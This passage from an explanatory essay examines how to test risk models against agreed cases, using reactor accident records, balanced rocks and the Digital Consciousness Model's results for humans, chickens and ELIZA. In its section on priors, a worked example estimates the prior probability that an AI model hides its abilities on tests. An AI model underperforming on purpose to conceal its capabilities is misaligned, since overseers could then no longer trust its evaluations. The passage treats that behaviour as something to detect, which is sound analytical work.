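| Rate the risk model predicts | Chance of no event in 50 years | Clean years needed to bring the chance down to 5% |
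|---|---|---|
| 0.1 a year | 0.7% | 30 |
| 0.01 a year | 61% | 300 |
| 0.0001 a year | 99.5% | 30,000 |

The record almost rules out the first model. The other two both pass, and the likelihood ratio between them is only 1.6, even though one predicts a hundred times as many events as the other.

Statisticians summarise the last column as the "rule of three". After T years without an event, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/T, because e^(−3) is about 5%. Fifty years without an event give a limit of 0.06 a year. The 0.3% limit for 1,000 spam filters in the previous section came from the same rule. An upper limit of 0.06 is no reason to think that the true rate is near 0.06.

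Confirming that a failure rate is very low takes a very long record. Murray and colleagues cite a US aviation rule that failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing must happen less than once per billion flight hours, or once in 114,155 aircraft-years. Confirming this only from a record with no such failures would take about three billion flight hours, or some 340,000 aircraft-years.

An analyst who wants a best estimate instead of an upper limit has to rely heavily on the prior. A US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) guide to reactor risk gives an example. US reactors have operated for about 3,840 reactor-years without a "large early release", a major escape of radioactivity before people nearby can be protected. The rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1 in 1,300 per reactor-year. The NRC's 95th percentile is about 1 in 10,000, because its prior already gave more weight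 to low rates. Its 5th percentile is about 1 in 500 million, which the NRC warns is especially sensitive to the mathematical assumptions.

The rule can also put a number on the upper bound that Murray and colleagues draw from the lack of recent biological attacks. The analyst first has to define an attack. Letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States in 2001, so counting attacks of that size gives a shorter period without an attack than counting only those that kill thousands. If the chosen definition gives 25 years without an attack, the upper limit is 0.12 attacks a year, or about one every eight years. That would be an alarming rate for attacks that kill thousands, so a risk model could pass this check and still be far too pessimistic.

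The limit could also be far too optimistic, because it assumes the rate has stayed constant. Most of those 25 years came before AI models that could help an attacker, so the record mainly limits the baseline risk. If AI made attacks ten times as frequent in the last two years, the record would count as 23 + 2 × 10 = 43 years at the old rate. The limit on the old rate would then be 0.07 attacks a year, but the limit on the current rate would be 0.7. An analyst who assumes no connection between the two rates can use only the last two years, which give a limit of 1.5 attacks a year. All these figures also assume that people noticed every attack and didn't mistake one for a natural outbreak.

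Murray and colleagues suggest that builders review a risk model if it predicts ten times the baseline damage but yearly estimates of real harm show no effect. This check could work for common harms such as cybercrime, but not for very rare ones. If the rate of a catastrophe rose from one in 1,000 years to one in 100, 99% of years would still pass without one.

### Reactor accidents

Nuclear engineers had to estimate the risk of accidents before any had occurred in the reactors they were studying. The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) traced the sequences of failures that could melt the fuel in a US reactor and combined their probabilities. Jackson and colleagues describe it as the first large-scale use of this method on a complex engineered system. It is an ancestor of the probabilistic frameworks for AI.

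At the time, reactors of the relevant types had run for about 200 reactor-years without melting any fuel. By the rule of three, this record ruled out only rates above 1.5% per reactor-year. The study's estimate was about 0.005%, or 1 in 20,000. If the true rate had been ten times higher, the chance of a clean record would still have been 90%, so passing this check gave the estimate very little support.

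After a critical outside review, NRC announced that it did not consider the study's figures for overall risk reliable. Then, in 1979, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. NRC's own history, *The Reactor Safety Study*, nevertheless describes the study as "rescued by a major reactor accident". The study had drawn attention to small leaks and operator errors, and both played a part at Three Mile Island. A single accident was also compatible with the study's estimate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, which implies about a 17% chance of at least one core-damage accident in the 3,840 reactor-years of US experience that NRC later counted.

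People have since compared many more estimates with the record. "Core damage" in the table means serious damage to the fuel, with or without melting.

| Basis | Core damage per reactor-year |
|---|---|
| Industry estimates for three newer designs, collected by Raju | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1.4 million |
| Risk models of operating US plants, collected by NRC | 1 in 250,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| US record, one accident in 3,840 reactor-years | 1 in 3,300 (90% range: 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,250) |
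| World record, eight accidents in 15,247 reactor-years | 1 in 1,900 |

In *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, Raju (2014) argues that the worldwide accident record discredits the industry's method. If core damage happened once in 10 million reactor-years, the expected number of accidents to date would be about 0.0015, but there were eight. Starting from a prior that treats all rates as equally likely, Raju calculates a probability of about 10^−31 that the true rate is that low. Even when he favours the industry by counting the three reactors at Fukushima as one accident and allowing for safety to improve over time, the highest probability he gets for any of the three designs is about 1 in 100 billion.

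NRC objects that such calculations treat all reactors as interchangeable. Even among US plants, the estimated rates differ by more than a factor of ten, and operators made many changes after Three Mile Island. NRC considers worldwide averages too coarse for regulation, but accepts that modellers should re-examine their methods if their results differ greatly from those averages.

NRC's objection weakens Raju's case against the newer designs. None of the eight accidents happened at a reactor of those designs, so the worldwide accident record tests them only if they resemble the older ones. Raju assumes that safety has improved by a factor of at most 50 since the early reactors, but the lowest estimate for a new design is 1,000 times lower than the highest for an operating US plant. Someone who believes in an improvement that large will reject Raju's assumption. We can't resolve this with data,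 because confirming a rate of one accident per 2 million reactor-years would take about 6 million reactor-years without an accident.

The estimates for operating US plants do better. They overlap with the 90% range from the US record, although that range is wide because it is based on one accident. NRC also found that the failure rates the models use for individual parts are generally consistent with operating experience.

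Raju is more persuasive in criticizing how the models combine those parts. The Fukushima complex had 13 backup diesel generators, and the 2011 tsunami disabled 12 of them at once. If each had an independent 10% chance of failing in a given year, the chance that exactly 12 would fail in the same year would be about 1 in 100 billion. Treating the generators as independent is the same mistake as counting five near-copies of a reference case as five separate tests. Jackson and colleagues report that most current AI risk models also assume independence, usually without justification. But an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it evade detection.

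The observed answer is also open to dispute. *Calculating nuclear accident probabilities from empirical frequencies* (2014) points out that there is no authoritative public record of nuclear accidents and that the definition of an accident is fuzzy. The estimates NRC collected from other authors range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 500 per reactor-year, partly because one author counted three accidents and another counted eleven. Knowledge about a past accident can also change. *WASH-1400* (1981), a paper named after the report number of a 1975 study, compared that study with operating experience and concluded that the study could not have underestimated the probability of a core melt. Nobody looked inside the damaged reactor at Three Mile Island until the following year, and about half of the core turned out to have melted.

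One way to get more data is to count near misses as well as accidents. *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) does this for Western reactors. To do the same, AI researchers would first have to document their near misses much better.

### Rocks that should have fallen

Seismologists face the opposite problem, since some of their models predict strong shaking more often than the evidence allows. Written records are far too short to test a prediction about shaking that happens once in 10,000 years. But boulders balanced on narrow bases may have stood for longer than that, and strong shaking would have knocked them over.

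In *Earthquake Hazard Uncertainties Improved Using Precariously Balanced Rocks*, Rood, Rood and colleagues (2020) studied seven such rocks near the Diablo Canyon nuclear power plant in California. Cosmic rays slowly produce a rare form of beryllium in exposed rock, and the researchers used its concentration to estimate that the rocks had kept their present shape for about 21,000 years. They also estimated how likely each rock was to topple at different levels of shaking.

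The hazard model for the site combined many alternative assumptions about faults and shaking. The researchers removed every combination that gave the most fragile rock less than a 5% chance of surviving. This cutoff is equivalent to the rule of three, by which 21,000 years without a fall almost excludes any model in which shaking topples the rock more often than once in 7,000 years.

The test lowered the average estimate of the shaking to expect once in 10,000 years by 27%, from 1.02 to 0.74 times the acceleration of gravity. It also narrowed the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles by 49%.

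However, the "agreed answer" here is only partly an observation. Anyone can see that the rock is standing, but researchers need another model to estimate what would have toppled it. An older method put the threshold for the most fragile rock at 0.23 times gravity. The newer one gives a 50% chance of toppling at 0.45 times gravity, with an uncertainty range of 0.27 to 0.74. The researchers warn that the older method could lead people to reject correct hazard models. Across their range of assumptions, the reduction in the average estimate ranges from 8% to 51%.

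The test is also limited because, as Rood and colleagues acknowledge, a standing rock can lower a hazard estimate but never raise it. Places with stronger shaking than the models predict may have no balanced rocks left to study, so a collection of such tests will tend to make hazard models look too pessimistic.

When a hazard model fails a test against balanced rocks, the failure doesn't show which part of the model is wrong. EARTH Magazine's *Balanced boulders in earthquake country highlight interconnected faults* reports on a study of 36 California rocks, all of which should have fallen under the predicted shaking. The researchers had tested the rocks' stability by putting replicas on shake tables and gently tilting some of the real ones. According to Popular Science's *Rocks' Balancing Act Gives New Insight Into Earthquakes*, the researchers suggested that the San Andreas and San Jacinto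 faults interact. If so, the error may be in the model's assumptions about how the faults behave, and the part that converts an earthquake into local shaking could be sound.

Testing a model against many rocks also requires deciding how many failures to tolerate. *Validation of earthquake ground-motion models in southern California, USA* (2022) tested several models of shaking against 20 rocks, and none was consistent with all 20. The researchers rejected only the model that conflicted with the most rocks. This leniency is defensible because even a correct model, if it had a 5% chance of failing on each of 20 independent rocks, would fail on at least one of them 64% of the time.

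Researchers disagree about how much to rely on the rocks. A later study examined five of them about 15 kilometres from the San Andreas fault, and Live Science's *Balanced boulders on San Andreas fault* reports that they implied up to 65% less shaking than official models. In Global Earthquake Model's *‘Rock recorders’ reveal drastic drop in earthquake hazard forecasts for Los Angeles*, the research team says the rocks "overturn the hazard model" for that part of the fault. American Scientist's *Gauging Earthquake Hazards with Precariously Balanced Rocks* argues more modestly that such observations should lead to refinements but will never replace hazard assessments. The 2022 test fits this modest view better, because removing the worst model lowered the average estimate by only 2–7%.

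## A full example: testing a model of AI consciousness on humans, chickens and ELIZA

The research organisation Rethink Priorities published the Digital Consciousness Model in January 2026 to estimate the probability that a system has experiences, meaning that it feels like something to be that system. Engineers can check a reactor model against decades of accident records, but researchers can check this one only against shared judgement. The target case was the leading language models of 2024, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. The reference cases were humans, chickens and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot.

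Shiller, Clatterbuck and colleagues write in *First-ever systematic, probabilistic benchmark of AI consciousness* that if AI systems are conscious, people may be harming them without knowing it. If the systems aren't conscious but people believe they are, people may neglect humans and animals to look after machines. A model that always gave a low probability of consciousness would encourage the first mistake, and one that always gave a high probability would encourage the second. The test therefore uses humans as the positive control and ELIZA as the negative control, with chickens somewhere between them.

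A probability of consciousness isn't enough to decide how to treat a system. *Introduction to the Digital Consciousness Model (DCM)* (Shiller, Clatterbuck and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the model on the Effective Altruism Forum. In the comments, Derek Shiller agrees with a reader that a conscious AI system might still have very little welfare at stake. He also warns against using the model's results directly in cost-benefit estimates.

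### From 206 indicators to one probability

The model combines 13 "stances", which are views about what counts as evidence of consciousness. Some are scientific theories, such as Global Workspace Theory, under which a system is conscious if it broadcasts selected information to many specialised processes. Others are rules of thumb, such as the Person-like stance, under which a system is more likely to be conscious if interacting with it feels like interacting with a person.

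Each stance gives weight to some of 20 general features, such as attention, intelligence and biological similarity to humans. Most features are too broad to judge directly, so the team broke them down into 206 indicators, such as whether the system is made of carbon and whether it keeps track of its own uncertainty.

The team described the strength of each link in words and converted the words into probabilities. The Attention Schema stance is that a conscious system has an internal model of its own attention, so self-modelling counts as "strong" support and as "strongly demanding", meaning that it is rare in systems that aren't conscious. These ratings imply that about 75% of conscious systems and 11% of other systems model themselves, a likelihood ratio of about 6.75. Every system starts with a prior probability of 1/6, or odds of 0.2. If self-modelling were the only evidence, the probability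 would rise to 57% (odds of 1.35) for a system that certainly has it and fall to about 5% for one that certainly lacks it.

Experts estimated how likely each system is to have each indicator. If their average for an indicator is 80%, the indicator is present in about 80% of the model's simulated runs. The team then combined the 13 stances, weighting each by how plausible 13 consciousness experts rated it on a scale from 0 to 10. Their ratings varied widely (from 0 to 9 for the Biological Analogy stance), but weighting the stances equally gave almost the same results.

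| System | Who judged the indicators | Median probability | Published likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | The team itself | 0.85 | 28.33 |
| Chickens | 2 experts | 0.47 to 0.49 | 4.6 |
| 2024 language models | 16 experts, 6 of whom answered every question | 0.08 | 0.43 |
| ELIZA | The team itself | 0.006 | 0.05 |

The team calculated the likelihood ratios by dividing the final odds by the starting odds. For humans, a probability of 0.85 is odds of 5.67, and dividing by the starting odds of 0.2 gives 28.33. The same calculation for ELIZA's 0.006 gives about 0.03. Rounding 0.006 up to 0.01 first gives the published 0.05.

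Shiller and colleagues don't endorse the probabilities, because those depend heavily on the prior. They are more confident in the comparisons between systems and in the direction of the evidence, which was against consciousness in the 2024 language models, but not decisively. The 0.08 applies only to those models, not to the first reasoning models, which the team left out, or to the far more capable AI models of late 2026.

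### All 13 stances get the easy cases right

Humans come out at 0.60 or higher under every stance and ELIZA at 0.03 or lower, so all 13 stances pass if the test requires only that humans are probably conscious and ELIZA almost certainly isn't. But the results for the 2024 language models range from 0.02 under Biological Analogy to 0.57 under Cognitive Complexity. The two easy cases therefore don't help in choosing between the stances, which is the choice that matters most for the language models.

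Humans are alive and think in complicated ways, whereas ELIZA is a short program that matches keywords to scripted replies. A rule based only on biology would get both cases right, and so would a rule based only on intelligence. Language models are intelligent but not alive, so the two rules disagree about them. As with the invented scoring scheme, extreme cases make a model look more accurate than it is.

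Chickens are more informative. They score 0.82 under Embodied Agency, which emphasises controlling a body, but only 0.2 under Higher-Order Thought, which requires a system to represent its own mental states. The two stances that give language models the highest scores, Cognitive Complexity and Person-like, also give chickens some of the lowest. Someone who is sure that chickens are conscious therefore has a reason to trust those stances less, which would lower the figure for language models. The team accepts this reasoning and suggests that such a person may give little or no weight to stances that deny animal consciousness. Unfortunately, people agree less about chickens than about the other reference cases.

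Another gap in the choice of cases is that both systems that should score high are animals, while the one that should score low is a computer program. Adding an oak tree, which is alive but almost universally considered unconscious, could show whether Biological Analogy scores living things too high. We can't test whether the biological stances score machines too low, because there is no machine that everyone agrees is conscious.

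*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), co-written by Arvo Muñoz Morán of the original team, proposes a complementary framework that makes this gap more important. It sorts theories by the level at which they locate consciousness, from outward behaviour through computation to the living body and its environment. Some theories hold that only living tissue, or only a certain physical mechanism, can support consciousness. The framework treats such a requirement as a possible veto, however well the system does on everything else. A veto on non-living systems would leave the results for humans and chickens unchanged and push those for both ELIZA and the language models towards zero. The results for the three reference cases would match the agreed answers whether or not the veto was justified.

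### What ELIZA's low score rules out

ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist by picking out keywords and asking plausible follow-up questions. It gave its name to the "ELIZA effect", people's tendency to see human qualities in very simple machines. The team included it partly to test whether the stances that favour language models would favour any program with slightly human-like behaviour. They didn't, and the team takes this as some indication that those stances aren't grossly anthropomorphic.

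However, the team knew exactly how ELIZA works when it filled in the program's answers, and language models are harder to assess. For example, one indicator is whether a system consistently prefers some activities to others, and the team acknowledges that an expert's answer may depend on what the expert thinks a preference is. If that view is correlated with the expert's opinion of machine consciousness, the opinion can bias the data.

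A reader of the launch announcement raised a similar problem, asking whether the survey distinguished between a language model having a trait and producing output, when prompted, that makes people attribute the trait to it. ELIZA's score doesn't help answer this, because nobody who has read its rules would be fooled. A tougher control would be a program that replays recorded human conversations. If experts judged it only from transcripts and credited it with many of the indicators, the team would know that fluent output can inflate the scores.

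### Six checks of unequal value

The team lists six ways of checking the model's accuracy. The first is to compare its results for familiar systems with common sense. Another is to check that the evidence moves the probability in the right direction in predictable cases. This check uses the same results but is easier to pass, since the human figure only has to rise above 1/6 and ELIZA's only has to fall below it. The model could hardly fail, because most of the indicators count in favour of consciousness and researchers developed the underlying theories by studying humans.

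The team also checks that the stances differ in sensible ways. For instance, a stance based on biology should give chickens a higher probability of being conscious than language models, and it does. But the team built that answer into the stance, so this check can only expose mistakes in the settings or the code.

A fourth check, which the team left for future work, is whether the probabilities for individual features look plausible. This could be among the most useful checks, because there are many more agreed answers about features than about consciousness. For example, people who disagree about whether chickens are conscious may still agree that chickens pay attention to things and learn from experience. An implausible probability for a feature would also show where the fault is.

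The remaining two checks are sensitivity tests. When the team varied the prior, the direction of the evidence and the ranking of the four systems stayed the same. This is guaranteed for a single stance with a fixed likelihood ratio, because a ratio above 1 raises any prior. It isn't guaranteed when stances are combined. For example, if two equally weighted stances have likelihood ratios of 10 and 0.1, their average raises a prior of 10% to 27% but lowers a prior of 90% to 73%. So the combined results could have failed this check, though passing it shows only that they are stable. Among the separate stances, the only exception was the one based purely on recurrent processing, or feedback loops. Under that stance, the evidence counted for consciousness in language models when a 50% prior was held loosely and against it when that prior was held firmly.

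In the last check, the team replaced its nine levels of support and demandingness with five and reran 11 of the stances. The overall pattern held, but under Global Workspace Theory the human figure fell from about 0.80 to about 0.40. The model has a serious problem if a leading theory makes humans more likely unconscious than conscious, so the human case can detect some bad settings. The team concluded that the coarser scale handles extreme cases such as humans and ELIZA less well. That is reasonable, but if those cases help decide which scale is better, they can't also be fully independent confirmation of the chosen scale.

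The wide gap between humans and ELIZA may also be partly due to double-counting. The model treats indicators as independent, given whether the feature above them is present. The team admits that this is unrealistic, but says that grouping related indicators reduces the problem. Still, the list contains both "Self-Representation" and "Self-Representations", with almost the same question under each. Humans presumably have both and ELIZA neither, so any double-counting widens the gap. Correcting for it would probably make the model do worse on its easiest cases.

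### Why humans get only 85%

Most people would say 85% is far too low for humans. The team offers four explanations and thinks only one of them points to a worrying weakness in the model.

First, the model uses only the indicators and ignores everything else, including each person's direct knowledge of being conscious. On this reading, the 85% is the probability that an unfamiliar species is conscious, given only this list of indicators. That is a fair account of what the model calculates, and it defends the 85%. But it also makes the human case a much weaker test, because people are certain that humans are conscious but have no agreed answer for a species they know only from a list of indicators.

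The team also points out that 1/6 is a low prior. With a prior of 50%, the human figure rises to 95%, and with 90% it is nearly 100%. This is correct, but a higher shared prior also raises the figures for language models and ELIZA, so the defence only works if those figures stay believable.

Low human scores could also mean that some of the theories are wrong. If experts doubt that humans have the architecture a theory requires, that may be a reason to doubt the theory. The human case could become a proper test if the team lowered the weight of stances that do badly on humans, though the effect would be modest. The purely recurrent stance gives humans 0.60 and Biological Analogy gives them 0.96, so if we take it as certain that humans are conscious, the weight of Biological Analogy relative to the purely recurrent stance would rise by a factor of 1.6. But the team also says that low human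 scores mostly reflect a shortage of good indicators for the stance. If a low score can always be blamed on the theory or its indicators, it can never count against the way the model combines them.

Finally, the team may have left out important evidence, and it expects that adding indicators will raise the human figure. That prediction could turn out to be wrong, but it would be a weak test if the team chose the new indicators because humans have them.

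The team defends the figure for chickens in similar ways, and adds that some researchers deny that chickens are conscious and a field-wide estimate should reflect their doubts. That is sensible, but it is hard to say what figure would have counted as a failure. The team's standard was that results should look plausible, with no numerical range, so it could have defended 0.3 or 0.7 just as easily.

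### Working backwards to the prior

One can also work backwards from the agreed answers and calculate which prior would produce them. Shiller describes this method in his forum comments. He says the team chose the 1/6 prior fairly early and didn't derive it this way, but "would probably have reconsidered" it if the results for humans, chickens and ELIZA had all been very implausible.

If the agreed answer for humans is 99%, the odds are 99 to 1. Dividing those odds by the published likelihood ratio of 28.33 gives prior odds of about 3.5 to 1, or a prior of 78%. If every system starts from that prior, the model gives about 60% for the 2024 language models and about 15% for ELIZA, a figure hardly anyone would accept.

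Now suppose ELIZA's probability of consciousness must not exceed 1%. With the published ratio of 0.05, the prior can be at most about 17%, which puts humans back at 85%. This limit matches the team's prior only because the 0.05 seems to come from a result rounded to 1%. With the unrounded ratio of 0.03, the prior could be as high as 25%, putting humans at about 90%.

No shared prior gives odds of both 99 to 1 for humans and 1 to 99 for ELIZA. Those odds differ by a factor of about 9,800. A shared prior multiplies both systems' likelihood ratios by the same number, so the evidence has to supply the whole difference. The published likelihood ratios differ by a factor of only about 570, or about 940 with the unrounded figure for ELIZA.

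The table uses the published ratios to show what each shared prior would imply.

| Shared prior | Humans | Chickens | 2024 language models | ELIZA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4% | 50% | 14% | 1.5% | 0.2% |
| 16.7% (the team's choice) | 85% | 48% | 8% | 1% |
| 51% | 97% | 83% | 31% | 5% |
| 78% | 99% | 94% | 60% | 15% |

Under a more lenient standard, where humans must reach 50% and ELIZA must stay at or below 5%, any shared prior between about 3% and 51% works. The figure for language models could then be anything from 1.5% to 31%, so the two agreed cases do little to narrow the estimate that people most want.

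These calculations are approximate because they treat each system's evidence as a single likelihood ratio. The model updates each stance separately and then combines them, so the overall ratio changes with the prior. The team's run with a 50% prior put humans at 95%, whereas a ratio of 28.33 would give 97%. Humans would therefore probably need a prior somewhat above 78% to reach 99%. The headline figures are also medians over many runs, not simple averages of the stances. For language models, one stance has a median of 0.57, three others are above 1/6 and none is below 0.02, so the average of the 13 medians must be at least 0.09.

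The obvious fix is to give different systems different priors. The team tried 90% for humans and chickens and 10% for language models and ELIZA. By the same approximation, humans then reach 99.6% and ELIZA falls to about 0.5%, so both meet the strict standard. But the prior odds, 9 and 1/9, differ by a factor of 81, which comes from the team's choice and not from the indicators. That choice also decides much of the result for language models in advance, since they come out at about 5% with the 10% prior and about 79% with the 90% prior. Tuning priors to agreed cases can be legitimate, but those cases are then no longer independent tests of the result.

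Shiller's remark is a reason to trust the absolute probabilities a little less, since the team might have replaced a prior that gave embarrassing results. It matters less for the comparisons, because changing a shared prior moves the probabilities for all four systems in the same direction. If the evidence in the model favoured ELIZA over chickens, a new prior would be very unlikely to reverse that order.

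### Objections from readers

Several readers objected to the weights given to the stances. One commenter on *Introduction to the Digital Consciousness Model (DCM)* imagined asking seven-year-olds which exponent describes how gravity weakens with distance. The correct answer is −2. If 60% of the children chose −2, 20% chose −20 and 20% chose −200, the weighted average would be about −45, which is absurd. The commenter argued that weights are unreliable if people guess them without looking at what they imply, and that wide disagreement calls for more research instead of a compromise.

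Shiller replied that he has a favourite stance but didn't push for it, because the team wanted a result that people with different views could accept as a group. He thinks such a result is worthwhile even if everyone finds it flawed. The gravity example is a little unfair, because one measurement would expose the error. The nearest equivalent for consciousness is the human case, which all the stances already pass.

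The reader of the launch announcement who asked about the survey had a more basic objection to averaging. The stances differ on what consciousness is, not only on which systems have it, so an average may not be the probability of any one thing. The reader suggested that reporting each stance separately, which the team also does, might be more defensible. The reader also asked how the team would tell an improved version of the model from one that merely gives different output. The reference cases help in part, since they revealed a problem with the five-level version, which gave humans only 0.40 under a leading theory. The team can't use them, though, to choose between two versions that give similar results for humans and ELIZA but different results for language models.

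Another forum commenter doubted that any current theory of consciousness is good enough to move people far from their priors. They said the project felt like "cargo cult science", but added that this was harsher than their real opinion. The team replied that the framework can take in better theories as they appear, and that many existing theories turned out to make fairly specific predictions. It also suggested representing the commenter's doubt as a separate stance, under which every feature provides only very weak evidence.

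Such a stance would leave every system close to the prior of 1/6. If it had half the weight and the team averaged the results, humans would fall to about 51% and ELIZA would rise to about 9%. The results for both familiar cases would then look wrong, even though it is reasonable to doubt the theories. The team considered adding an unknown theory to the model but decided against it, because nobody knows how probable such a theory is or what it would predict about any of the four systems.

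## Setting priors and repairing a model without passing off intuition as a result

When a risk model gets an agreed case wrong, its builder has five options: correct an input, change a parameter, change the structure, narrow the model's scope, or give up the agreed answer. Any of these can end the conflict, but they can have very different effects on the target case.

The four-trait scheme gave the spam filter a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. Suppose it gives a powerful new AI model a 20% chance. The table shows one example of each option.

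| Repair | Spam filter | New AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct an input: lower the filter's autonomy score, because users can retrieve hidden messages | Practically 0% | 20% |
| Change a parameter: divide every probability in the conversion table by 1,000 | 0.005% | 0.02% |
| Change the structure: multiply the trait scores | Practically 0% | Close to 20%, if all four scores are near the maximum |
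| Narrow the scope: cover only general-purpose AI models | No estimate | 20% |
| Give up the agreed answer | 5% | 20% |

Unless the analyst accepts the 5%, they can truthfully report that the scheme no longer gets the spam filter wrong. But dividing by 1,000 also makes the new AI model look almost harmless, while narrowing the scope leaves that model's estimate at 20%. An analyst who already thought 20% was too high will be tempted to divide, and one who was already worried about AI will be tempted to narrow the scope.

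### Why a failure doesn't show what to repair

The physicist Pierre Duhem argued that experiments don't straightforwardly refute hypotheses, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pierre Duhem*. A hypothesis yields a prediction only in combination with other assumptions, so a wrong prediction shows that something in the combination is false, but not what. *The Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* calls this "holist underdetermination". Any of several faults could explain the spam filter's 5%, and even the claim that 5% is wrong assumes that people would have noticed if a spam filter had caused a catastrophe.

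It may always be logically possible for a builder to save a favourite part of a model by changing another part, but Laudan argues in *Demystifying Underdetermination* that this doesn't make it reasonable. He takes the point from Duhem himself, who thought that some opinions are unreasonable even though they involve no contradiction.

The analyst can often find the reasonable repairs by checking what else each one implies. Giving up the agreed answer would contradict the long clean record of spam filters. Anyone can look up whether users can retrieve hidden messages. Multiplying the scores makes the missile program look safe, so that repair is at best incomplete. Narrowing the scope is harder to assess, because it implies nothing about any other case. The analyst needs a reason for it that doesn't depend on the failure, such as that the trait scores were designed for systems that can do many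 different tasks. Otherwise they could exclude every case the scheme gets wrong.

The initial suspicion matters a lot when repairing a model, as an example in *Bayesian Workflow* shows. Gelman, Vehtari and colleagues (2020) describe a forecast of the 2020 US presidential election that some of them built for *The Economist*. At one point it gave Joe Biden a 99% chance of winning the national vote. The team thought this was too high, so they looked for problems, found bugs in the code and increased the correlations between states, which lowered the forecast to 98%.

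This repair is more credible than most. The bugs were errors regardless of the forecast they produced, and the team accepted 98% even though it was still high. But Gelman and colleagues admit that they might never have looked for the bugs if the 99% hadn't bothered them. They could have missed a bug that lowered the forecast to a more comfortable 90%. After a repair, builders should search just as hard for errors that push the result in the opposite direction.

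### Working backwards from imaginary evidence

Fitting a model to answers that people already accept is sometimes legitimate. The statistician I. J. Good recommended a version of it for people who can't say what their prior is. He calls it the "device of imaginary results" in *46656 Varieties of Bayesians* (1971). You imagine some experimental results, judge how probable the hypothesis would then be, and work back to the prior this judgement implies.

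For example, suppose a woman says she can predict coin flips by telepathy. If she can, she will get every flip right, whereas someone guessing has a 50% chance on each, so each correct prediction doubles the odds that she is telepathic. If you would need 20 correct predictions in a row before you thought telepathy as likely as not, your prior odds are about 1 to 2^20, or one in a million. Most people find it easier to imagine the 20 predictions than to choose directly between one in a million and one in a billion.

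The same method can set a prior that an AI model is hiding its abilities. Suppose a test catches 50% of models that hide their abilities and wrongly flags 1% of those that don't, so each positive result has a likelihood ratio of 50. An analyst who would need two independent positive results to believe there is a 50% chance that the model is hiding its abilities has prior odds of 1 to 2,500, or a prior of 0.04%.

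*The Foundations of Statistical Inference* (1962) records a 1959 seminar where Good discussed the method with other statisticians. He stressed that people should imagine many different results to check that their judgements are consistent. If 20 correct predictions would raise your probability of telepathy from one in a million to 50%, then 30 should raise it to 99.9%. You may refuse to go that high because by then you would suspect a trick. In that case, you left trickery out of the calculation, and one in a million isn't your real prior for telepathy.

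Another participant, C. B. Winsten, objected to describing this as an application of Bayes' theorem. He saw it as a way to find out what someone believes, and preferred to call the resulting numbers "weights" rather than probabilities unless the person will use them in a further experiment. L. J. Savage replied that anyone who takes consistency seriously can argue from the prior to the final probability or back. Both points seem right. Working backwards is a legitimate way to find a prior, but the resulting prior measures somebody's opinion.

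Working backwards can also show that people's judgements conflict with a model's evidence, as it did with the agreed answers for humans and ELIZA.

### Checking priors before the data arrive

Statisticians now use simulation to do something similar for models with many parameters. *Toward a principled Bayesian workflow in cognitive science* (Schad, Betancourt and Vasishth, 2019) describes a prior predictive check, in which the researcher repeatedly draws random parameter values from the priors and uses them to simulate data. If too many simulated results are implausible, the researcher changes the priors or the model. For a study of reading speed, the researcher could decide beforehand that times below 50 milliseconds or above 2,000 milliseconds should be rare.

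The check can expose unintended assumptions. Gelman and colleagues simulated a model that adds up yes/no traits to predict a yes/no outcome, giving each trait's weight a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Under this harmless-looking prior, the simulated share of "yes" outcomes varied widely when the model had two traits, but was usually close to 0 or 1 when it had 15.

An AI risk model could easily have the same fault. Suppose it sets the log-odds of danger (the natural logarithm of the odds) to the sum of such weights. For a system with two traits, only about 4% of random draws give a probability below 5% or above 95%, but for a system with 15 traits, about 45% do. Adding traits would therefore make the model very confident even if the builder never intended it to be.

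*Using history matching for prior choice* (2016) chooses priors by how the model should behave on specified hypothetical data. In *PriorWeaver* (2025), the analyst constructs an imaginary dataset, and software derives priors from it and shows what they predict. If the predictions are implausible, such as negative incomes, the analyst can try again. *Reviews of our Bayesian Workflow book* (2026) reports that the new textbook's writers now do much more prior predictive checking than they used to.

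*Applying Bayesian Analysis Guidelines to Empirical Software Engineering Data* (2021) says that such simulation "is not cheating". This is because the check doesn't use the real data, which can still correct the prior afterwards. The researcher who studies reading speed, for example, will still measure how fast people read.

Builders of AI risk models usually can't use this defence. They have no record of catastrophes to correct a poor prior, so most of their assumptions carry through to the verdict on the target case. Schad and colleagues illustrate that when data provide little information about a parameter, the final estimate depends heavily on the prior. A prior that would be harmless in a study with thousands of measurements can therefore determine the result of a risk model.

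### Reflective equilibrium

Philosophers have a broader defence of fitting theories to agreed cases. Nelson Goodman argued that we justify rules of inference by bringing them into agreement with the particular inferences we accept. John Rawls applied the idea to moral principles and judgements, and called the result "reflective equilibrium". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, the key idea is to test our beliefs against one another and revise them at every level, including both the rules and the judgements about cases.

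For example, the analyst might add a fifth trait, what the system controls, because the four-trait scheme rated the missile program as safe. The new version then gives a high score to a hospital's drug-dispensing robot, which the analyst had considered harmless. The analyst learns that the robot could give a whole ward the wrong dose, so they revise their judgement of the robot and keep the new scheme. An analyst who only adjusts the scheme isn't following Rawls's method, because they never test their judgements.

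The method also needs a rule about which judgements to admit. The Stanford Encyclopedia's newer entry discusses a view that admits any intuition. Rawls preferred "considered judgements", which people make calmly and with confidence when they have nothing to gain from a particular answer. His standard would exclude many opinions about AI risk, including those of people who sell AI models or have built careers on warning about them.

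### Cummins and Galileo's telescope

Cummins (1998), in *Reflections on reflective equilibrium*, agrees that scientists adjust theories and data to each other all the time. He thinks reflective equilibrium gets its authority from its resemblance to this practice, but that the resemblance is misleading because scientists can check their instruments.

When Galileo reported mountains on the Moon, his critics could fairly ask whether the telescope had produced them. He could check by pointing it at objects of known size, shape and distance and seeing what distortions it introduced. *The Calibration Challenge to Philosophical Intuitions* (Irikefe, 2024) explains why Cummins thinks nobody can do this for philosophical intuitions. The check would need correct answers that didn't come from intuition, even that of experts, since nobody has checked theirs either. A complete theory of the subject could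 supply those answers, but if we had one, we wouldn't need the intuitions.

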